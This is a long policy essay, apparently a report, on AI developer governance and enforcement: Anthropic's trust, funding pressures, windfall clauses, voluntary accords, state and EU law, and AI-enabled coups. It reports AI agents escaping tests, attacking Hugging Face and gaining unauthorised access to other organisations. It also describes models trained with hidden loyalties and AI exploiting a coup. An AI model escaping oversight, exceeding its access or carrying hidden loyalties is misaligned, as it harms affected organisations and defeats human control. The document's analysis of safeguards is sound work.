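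Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five still serving. The other trustees are now the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz says the trustees look like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. The original five included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment.

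The trust's majority is not fully secure, because one of its four seats is "designated". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a board committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove the director without cause, and let employees vote on the matter. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three seats, the same number as the founders.

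Vacancies weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that a director chosen by the trust resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in October. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break ties, so the trust had gone months without the majority it was entitled to. A charter could prevent this by letting the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote.

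The trust also has little direct control over releases. According to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but loops found that the charter gave it only advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who disliked a planned release would have to persuade their directors or replace them, perhaps within days.

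Shareholders may be able to change the trust itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained in 2023 that most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without it. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops. The threshold matters a good deal now that the founders have 50.1% of the general vote. If their votes counted toward the supermajority, they would need half of the other votes to reach a 75% threshold and 80% of them to reach a 90% threshold.

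| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The foundation | The trust chooses four, and the founders choose three |
| Who chooses the foundation's directors or the trustees | The foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees |
| Financial stake of the overseeing body | About 26% of the company in October 2025 | None |
| Outside check on changes | Two attorneys general receive advance notice | None for most changes, though shareholders can overrule the trustees |

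A better design would combine the role OpenAI's arrangement gives public officials with overseers who, like Anthropic's, don't lose money when they stop a release.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to include results for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had spent $5 billion on computing power under expensive short-term contracts. Its commitments to future spending, almost all on computing and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

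According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), about $70.7 billion of this falls due within a year of the end of September, while revenue over that year would be $68 billion if it stayed at $17 billion a quarter. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November, so a pause would not bankrupt it quickly, but it would still be very expensive. If revenue would otherwise grow by 25% a quarter, a six-month pause in releases that stopped this growth for two quarters would reduce revenue over the next year by $41 billion, from about $123 billion to about $82 billion.

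In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic may soon provide some evidence, because it warns in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo says meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules.

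Some of this pressure comes from developers' contracts with suppliers, so changing the terms could reduce it. A developer could negotiate the right to postpone payments if an independent body ordered a pause. Suppliers would charge for this right, but the developer could then follow the order without having to find billions of dollars for computers it wasn't using.

### How companies drift towards profit

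The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended their missions against the wrong people. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs may increase the company's pollution first, to make it less attractive to such a bidder.

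The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, as both AI companies did. But the companies also depend on scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, and start-ups often pay for both partly with shares. Employees and suppliers, whom the article calls "superstakeholders", then want higher profits, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by leaving or switching off its servers.

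According to the article, this defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The company's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and employees were hoping to sell some of their shares when the board dismissed Altman. Outside investors began to pull out of such sales. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Altman had once said that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". The article acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative. Employees may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that explained little.

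Events since then mostly fit the prediction. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. Anthropic wrote in its first safety policy, in September 2023, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. Its suppliers have also become large owners. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, and that Broadcom, which sells it equipment and offers to finance its payments, bought about $1 billion of shares in November.

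It's less clear that employees and suppliers caused the drift. The shares Amazon and Google hold carry no general votes, and Zinner notes that a supplier with contractual rights has not necessarily used them to apply pressure. Competition alone could explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, since the payoff table contains no employees or suppliers. Anthropic also turned down money in early 2026, when it refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, despite threats to its government business. Its third-quarter costs included $2 billion for matching donations, which suggests that some employees are giving away many of their shares.

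Anthropic replies that safety research requires frontier models, that commercial success pays for them, and that a careful company can push its rivals to improve. It calls the trust an experiment and said in 2023 that it was not ready to recommend it to others. OpenAI argued that donations and capped returns could not raise enough money to develop AGI. Some critics worry instead that boards can be too insulated. Fried, quoted by Fortune, compares OpenAI's old board with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could damage its owner, Unilever, and were hard to remove.

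The companies' reply explains why a safety-minded developer would want revenue, but it could also justify almost any commercial decision. A developer could make this reply easier to test by stating publicly, before each training run, which results would lead it to delay a release. Outsiders could then see whether the developer kept its word when a delay became expensive.

### Seats for workers and the public

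One proposed remedy is to give board seats to people other than investors. In Germany, employees' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. At Volkswagen, 10 of the 20 supervisory board members represented employees and two represented the state of Lower Saxony, so private investors were in a minority. This did not stop Volkswagen from fitting millions of cars with software that cheated emissions tests, as regulators revealed in 2015. The employees' and state's representatives may not have known about the software, but they wanted the company to sell cars and protect jobs.

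Employees who own shares in an AI developer have even more reason to favour growth. They are more useful as a source of information, because they often know about a problem before the board does. A developer could let its safety staff elect a director who owns no shares and can speak directly to independent evaluators.

Directors drawn from the public would have less to gain from a release than other directors, provided the company did not pay them in shares. Two public directors on a board of seven could not win a vote by themselves, but the charter could let them order an independent test before a release. The charter should also say that they may put public safety before profit, because a director's ordinary legal duties are to the company and its shareholders.

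### Charters that outsiders can enforce

A charter commitment is weak if the only people who can enforce it would profit from breaking it. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the company's interests. If the company is listed, holding $2 million of shares is enough to sue, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at their offer price of $83. A charity could buy that many and sue, but it would probably lose. Courts rarely second-guess directors who took care and had no conflict of interest, and a duty to "balance" interests permits a wide range of decisions.

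Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the trust's legal advisers say the company and some large, long-term shareholders can sue the trustees. These shareholders might sue if the trustees' caution cost them money, but they are unlikely to complain if the trustees allow an unsafe release that makes a profit.

Anthropic could name a public-interest enforcer, such as a state official or an independent governance body, in the trust agreement. The charter should also contain specific promises. For example, a court could easily decide whether a developer had kept a promise not to release a model until an assigned evaluator had tested it for 30 days. Any change to that promise should require the enforcer's consent, since a company under pressure could otherwise amend it just before a release.

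OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general come closer to this. But attorneys general have many other duties and, as elected politicians, may hesitate to confront a large local employer. They would also need their own technical advice to know when the foundation's safety committee failed to stop a release it should have stopped.

### Pay and debt linked to safety

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also suggests changing what superstakeholders earn. A developer could give employees more shares after three years if it met its safety goals, and fewer if it did not. An independent body would have to judge the results, and the article suggests one like Anthropic's trust. But an employee could collect the shares long before a hidden danger appeared, and few people would accept a job that made them wait 15 years for their shares.

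Another option is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps its social commitments. Suppose a developer raises $10 billion this way and promises to slow down for five years. Breaking the promise costs it $10 billion once, but racing is worth $11 billion every year in the payoff table. Ignoring interest, the bond would have to exceed $55 billion to outweigh five years of racing. Few investors would lend that much knowing that they won't be repaid if the developer keeps its promise.

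### Sharing extreme profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Making the promise costs a company little because such profits are unlikely, and it would have to pay a large sum only if it grew rich enough to afford it. Unlike Bostrom's model, in which people receive profits by owning shares, the clause could benefit people who have nothing to invest.

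Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a clause requires a company to give away none of its first $120 billion of annual profit, 1% of profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away about $171 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing at present, since even its revenue, annualized from the third quarter, is below $120 billion.

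A windfall clause shares the benefits of a race but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the two companies in the payoff table had to give away half of any market profit above $20 billion, a company that raced while its rival slowed down would earn $21.5 billion instead of $29 billion. That is still more than the $18 billion it would earn by slowing down too. If it had to give away everything above $20 billion, it would earn only $14 billion by racing and would do better to slow down. But it would have to trust its rival to do the same, because a company that slows down while its rival races still loses $1 billion.

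OpenAI's cap on returns was a strict promise of this kind, and its removal in 2025 shows how hard such promises are to keep as large profits become more likely. Anthropic's current promises, unlike OpenAI's cap, don't depend on extreme profits. Its founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company has put about 5% of itself into a Public Benefit Fund, whose shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Even after giving away 80% of about 240 million shares, each founder would keep a stake worth about $4 billion.

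Developers would need to sign a windfall clause as a binding contract while large profits still seemed unlikely. The contract would also have to cover their subsidiaries, so that developers could not avoid payment by moving profits to them. The recipients should have no say over which models a developer may release, because they would otherwise face the same temptation as the OpenAI Foundation.

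## Making decisions binding

A windfall clause is worth having only if someone can sue the developer for breaking it. Most multi-stakeholder bodies have no such power over their members. The largest study of them, MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), found that they could do little once a company stopped cooperating. It covers 40 international bodies that set standards for companies, in industries from forestry and mining to toys and the internet. More than 10,000 companies took part in these bodies, including 13 of the world's 20 largest by revenue.

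### What 40 standards bodies achieved

MSI Integrity, a research organisation that began at Harvard Law School, drew on ten years of work. Its staff interviewed hundreds of people, including the bodies' own employees and the workers those bodies aimed to protect. They also read more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures and sat in on meetings.

Among the bodies that disclosed who made their decisions, 98% included both industry and civil society, 40% included governments and 13% included affected people, such as farm workers or people living near a mine. The figures are shares of bodies, not seats, so a body with nine company representatives and one campaigner would count towards the 98%. None of the bodies gave affected people a majority.

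MSI Integrity reached six main findings:

1. The bodies became influential because governments, the UN and well-known charities endorsed them, but that influence is fading as some campaign groups leave.
2. Companies kept most of the power. Campaigners had less money and usually needed companies' votes to pass a reform.
3. Many standards were weak or narrow. Of eight prominent bodies covering supply chains, only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date.
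4. Monitoring was poor. Most bodies did not require any unannounced inspections.
5. Victims rarely got redress. Almost a third of the bodies had no complaints procedure, and only 7 of the 27 that had one disclosed what came of particular complaints.
6. There was little evidence of benefit. Only 5 of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effect on affected people in the previous five years.

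MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives are good places to learn, experiment and build trust, but cannot replace regulation. Governments should treat the appearance of one as a sign that a law is missing.

The organisation's director went further in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, saying that the bodies had become "captured and dominated by corporations". The study supports "dominated" better than "captured", because most of its evidence is about rules that favoured companies, often from the start. Showing that companies had turned a sound body towards their own interests would take a record of decisions over time. The sixth finding is also limited, because a body that never measured its effects may still have had some. The findings on monitoring and complaints are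 stronger, since they come from written procedures that anyone can check.

Bennett Freeman, who helped found or govern four of these bodies, replied on the blog of the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to give up on them. Their founders wanted to supplement governments that could not or would not act, not replace them. He added that abuses that did not happen are hard to count. Each of the four had faults that its members could fix. For example, the Fair Labor Association, which monitors clothing and farm supply chains, had no trade unions on its board, and a scheme for security guards at oil and mining sites disclosed too little to outsiders.

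Freeman, who has an interest in defending these bodies, and MSI Integrity both want more law, but they disagree about whether a weak body helps to bring it about. MSI Integrity fears that a weak body hinders it, because more than three-quarters of the bodies used words such as "fair", "responsible" or "sustainable" in their name or mission, and few shoppers or politicians read the standard behind the label. An AI body that described a developer as "responsible" could give legislators a reason not to legislate. Its charter should therefore say that membership is not evidence that a developer has met any legal duty.

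### Contracts that workers can enforce

MSI Integrity's counterexample is a group of agreements that workers design and can legally enforce. The best known followed the collapse of Bangladesh's Rana Plaza building in April 2013, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to make sure that factories could afford repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

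The unions could also take a brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases against two brands. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

An AI body could copy the buyers' commitment in the 2013 Bangladesh Accord, under which clothing brands agreed to stop buying from factories that refused to take part in its safety program. Suppose hospitals, banks and government departments signed a contract to stop buying from any developer that turned away an assigned evaluator. If they provided a quarter of the revenue of a developer that earned $20 billion a year, the developer would lose $5 billion a year for as long as it refused. Customers would sign only if they could switch to another developer, so the contract would work badly in a monopoly. Someone would also have to be able to sue on behalf of the public, who have no union to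 do it for them as the garment workers did. Most brands signed the Accord only after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

### Two sets of promises

Nothing in the recent voluntary agreements on AI comes close to this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls worked, and form a board committee to review the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies also said they would try to stop their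 systems from hacking others (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would end up "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but a company that reported a competitor's missed audit would invite questions about its own audits, and all six would lose if a scandal led Congress to legislate.

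In December the companies agreed on their first deadlines with a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form a safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to convene its board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had reported anything.

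The developer also chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and writes the standards that the auditor checks. If those standards allowed a model to give dangerous help in 5% of test attempts, the auditor could truthfully certify a model that did so in 4%. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, asked who would audit the auditors. In the accord's favour, the signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might later make sense, and the new dates at least let outsiders see who misses them.

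The Paris Call of 9 November involved more kinds of party, but its terms are looser. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as the first signatories. Government.nl's later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Stanciuc reported that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

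Developers promised in Paris to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let an evaluator test a model before release could carry on as before without breaking this promise. The signatories set no common limit on risk and appointed nobody to check compliance. The wording also varies between official copies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

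The signatory companies promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little today because few such standards exist, but a government that wrote one could hold the companies to that promise.

### State laws

California turned a voluntary commitment into a legal duty in 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

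The developer still writes its own plan. It can weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company for ignoring its promises or lying about them, but not for making weak ones. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required yearly independent audits. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report emphasised transparency.

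New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A large developer would probably care more about bad publicity or what a court case might reveal.

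### The EU's code of practice

The EU combined a voluntary code with a law that binds companies whether or not they sign. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but mostly leaves open how they do so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped develop the code. Deloitte puts the number consulted at over 1,400 and says disagreements among them delayed the code by two months. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, ran four working groups, published three drafts for comment and wrote the final text without a vote by participants. Developers therefore had no reason to pack the meetings with supporters, but they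 had more reason to seek private meetings with the chairs.

The European Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that other participants had far fewer chances to make their case. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance and promised to share the minutes with everyone. It had a good reason to hold them, since only developers could say whether a test was practical. But minutes let other groups answer an argument only after the chairs have heard it. The chairs could have asked developers their factual questions in writing and published the replies before each draft.

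The third draft made it optional to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and several of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected. In the final code, developers must consider such risks, but only four risks always require a full assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The change suited developers, but that does not prove that the workshops caused it, because companies had many other ways to press the same point.

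The large developers' strongest leverage was probably their freedom not to sign the code. If all of them had refused, the Commission would have been embarrassed, so the chairs had to keep asking what companies would accept. The AI Act limited this leverage, because a developer that refused still had to obey the law and prove its compliance in some other way.

Most of the large Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's help in showing compliance on that subject, so xAI must show in another way that it meets the rules on copyright and transparency.

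Developers that sign the code receive lighter treatment. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork. The law firm Bristows notes that in the first year, the Commission's AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This is a fair reward for cooperation if the code is sound, but any flaw in the code weakens enforcement against nearly every large developer. One possible flaw is an exception to the rule on outside testing. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test their most advanced models, but need not do so if they search properly and cannot find qualified ones. Few qualified evaluators exist, so developers could rely on this exception often.

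### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can demand documents, test models itself and fine companies. Sixty independent experts advise it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which many of the 40 bodies MSI Integrity studied lacked.

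The AI Office's first cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. Some attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both developers voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call gives anyone the power to send such requests.

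The AI Office may still lose. The AI Act exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. The AI Office might answer that the exemption does not cover a model already on sale, or that breaking into someone else's computers no longer counts as testing. The exemption seems to be written for models that stay where their developers put them during testing.

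Formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. That is about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation, but racing was worth $11 billion a year to each developer in the earlier payoff table. Even a developer sure of being fined $2 billion would still gain more by racing than by slowing down. The AI Office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost much more.

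The comparison below runs from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who took part | What developers must do | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Governments, companies and a few civil society groups | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms and support outside testing "where appropriate" | Nobody in particular | Embarrassment |
| White House accord | The US president and six companies | Set up controls, hire an auditor and form a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | Embarrassment, and perhaps a law later |
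| California and New York laws | State legislators and governors | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million in California, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| EU AI Act and code | EU legislators; about 1,000 participants for the code | Assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm | The AI Office | Up to 3% of yearly sales, or withdrawal of the model |

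### Bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

A federal law could apply to every American developer before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is more than either state could seek for one violation, but still little to a company with tens of billions in revenue. The Casar and Sanders proposal would go further and ban superintelligence. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

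According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), safety advocates thought the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

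The objection about courts is the most important because it concerns the burden of proof. Suppose tests on a new model are inconclusive, and experts estimate a 20% chance that it could help cause a catastrophe. If the government must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, it will lose, and the developer can release the model. If the developer must show that the chance is below 1%, it will lose on the same evidence and cannot release the model. Early tests of a new kind of system will often be inconclusive, so the burden of proof may determine the outcome more often than the test results do.

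One advantage of Anthropic's approach is that a judge could stop an official from blocking a model for political reasons. A law could keep that protection and still put the burden of proof on the developer. For example, the government could order a 30-day pause on its own, and a judge would then decide whether the developer had presented enough evidence to end it.

If a developer hired a lenient, unlicensed evaluator, a court would have only that firm's evidence unless the government ran tests of its own.

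### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also act without a new law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The case will test Dickinson's argument that general law, applied by judges, can achieve much of what AI rules are meant to achieve. A lawsuit has several strengths as a way to bind a developer. OpenAI did not have to agree to it, lawyers can demand internal documents, and a ruling on which safeguards were adequate would serve as a warning to every other developer. A company would also find it hard to capture a court in which it appears only occasionally.

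But the state sued four months after the attack, and such cases can take years. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. A settlement could impose binding duties, such as giving assigned evaluators access, but the two sides would negotiate it in private. A judge or the attorney general could publish the proposed terms and invite comments before they become final.

Lawsuits may also make developers more secretive. OpenAI let METR investigate this attack, but its lawyers may advise against that next time. In the US, people suing for damages after a plane crash can't use the official investigators' report as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI incidents would be a partial solution, because it would give developers less reason to keep investigators out.

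### Rules that may be wrong and promises that may be dropped

The usual argument for relying on companies' voluntary promises is that legislators do not know enough yet to write binding rules. The EU's experience partly supports this. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Act's research exemption may turn out to be another mistake, and a law takes longer to correct than a company's own policy, which can change in a week.

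A company can drop a voluntary commitment in a week, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Laws are harder to drop, though governments can delay them. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

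Suppose a rule requires 90 days of testing when 30 would be enough, and the extra delay costs society $10 billion a year. The alternative is for developers to promise to test properly. If they break that promise, the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster rises by four percentage points, an expected loss of $40 billion a year. The rule is then better whenever the chance that developers break the promise is above 25%, even if everyone knows the rule is three times too strict. For something like labelling AI-generated pictures, where a broken promise might cost $1 billion, the promise would be better.

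If the rule targets the wrong danger, developers might spend 90 days on useless tests and still release an unsafe model. Society would then lose $50 billion, which is worse than having no rule. An early law should therefore specify duties that are unlikely to be mistaken, such as giving an assigned evaluator access before release, reporting incidents and stopping when told to. The choice of tests and the number of days can go in a schedule that the governance body updates.

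The body would also need a rule for changing the schedule, because a developer will lobby hardest where changes are easiest. One option is to make the schedule easier to tighten than to loosen. On the 15-seat board, 8 votes could add a test immediately, while removing one would take 10 votes, published evidence and 90 days' notice. California could add a similar rule for developers' own safety plans, letting a company strengthen its plan at once but making it wait 90 days to weaken it. A developer that wanted to drop a promise just before a release would then have to keep the promise for that release or delay the release.

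## Guarding against control by one government or a small group

A law that stops a developer from abandoning a promise works only if officials enforce it and obey the law themselves. They do so partly because nobody can govern alone. A president who defies a court still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out orders, and some may refuse. If AI could do their work, the president would no longer need their cooperation.

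### Why rulers and owners need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and the special forces commander later testified that he had disobeyed an order to drag legislators out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 legislators who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

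As a rough model, suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 people to follow orders, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, that chance would rise to 82%. Real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their refusals tend to come in waves rather than independently, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who could stop it.

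Owners need their workers' cooperation too. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, which would not have worked if AI could have done their jobs. Governments also need taxpayers. The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If most of that money came from a few AI companies instead, a government would lose less by ignoring everyone else. It would not necessarily turn on its citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969, but it already had strong institutions.

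The safeguards in earlier sections all rely on this dependence. Evaluators need employees who will hand over records, courts need police who will enforce a ruling, and a citizens' assembly needs politicians who fear voters.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought analysed the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which Davidson discussed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper is about people who use AI to seize power, not AI systems that seize it for themselves. It describes three routes, which a plotter could combine:

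- A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone who helps to train a model could give it a hidden loyalty. Armies and agencies that adopted the model would adopt the loyalty too, and the model might pass it on to later models that it helped to build.
- A few people could have sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's, which would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers.

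A head of government is best placed to demand personal loyalty, while a developer's executives and engineers are best placed to hide one.

Forethought wants developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and protect them from insiders as well as thieves. It also wants developers to share their best capabilities with several institutions instead of one. It wants governments to make these steps mandatory, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and require AI systems in government to follow the law over any individual's orders.

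US policy has moved away from letting suppliers act as a check on military AI. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that bars suppliers from disabling AI that the military has deployed unless the government approves, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the aim as AI that is controllable and leaves clear lines of accountability. The government has a good argument, because a company that could switch off an army's equipment during a war would itself have a dangerous amount of power. But the ban also takes away the power of one of the few outsiders who could stop an unlawful use. A law could instead give a court or a committee of legislators the power to order a shutdown.

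Sceptics can reply that soldiers and officials are hard to replace, since factories have to build the robots and armies buy equipment slowly. This probably gives governments some time, but a plotter would need to automate only the units carrying out the coup. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

Sharing powerful AI could also help criminals and terrorists. Forethought therefore proposes sharing it with institutions that can check one another, such as legislatures, courts and auditors, rather than with everyone. This limits the danger, but someone must still choose the institutions, and a president who did so could leave out critics.

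An attempted coup by humans would also give an opening to an AI model with aims of its own, because the plotters would have to rely on AI to seize power while few people could check what it was doing. People who worry more about AI systems taking power for themselves might miss this risk if they see a human coup as a sign that the AI at least obeys its users.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a coup. After a disputed election, each side may accuse the other of seizing power, and a model that refuses to help with unlawful seizures has to decide whose orders are lawful. Its rules could bar it from helping either side use force until a named court had ruled, but that would work only while the court was independent.

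No AI-enabled coup has happened yet, so nobody can test the analysis against a real case. But several of the safeguards are cheap, and they would be nearly impossible to introduce after a coup.

### Who has the computing power

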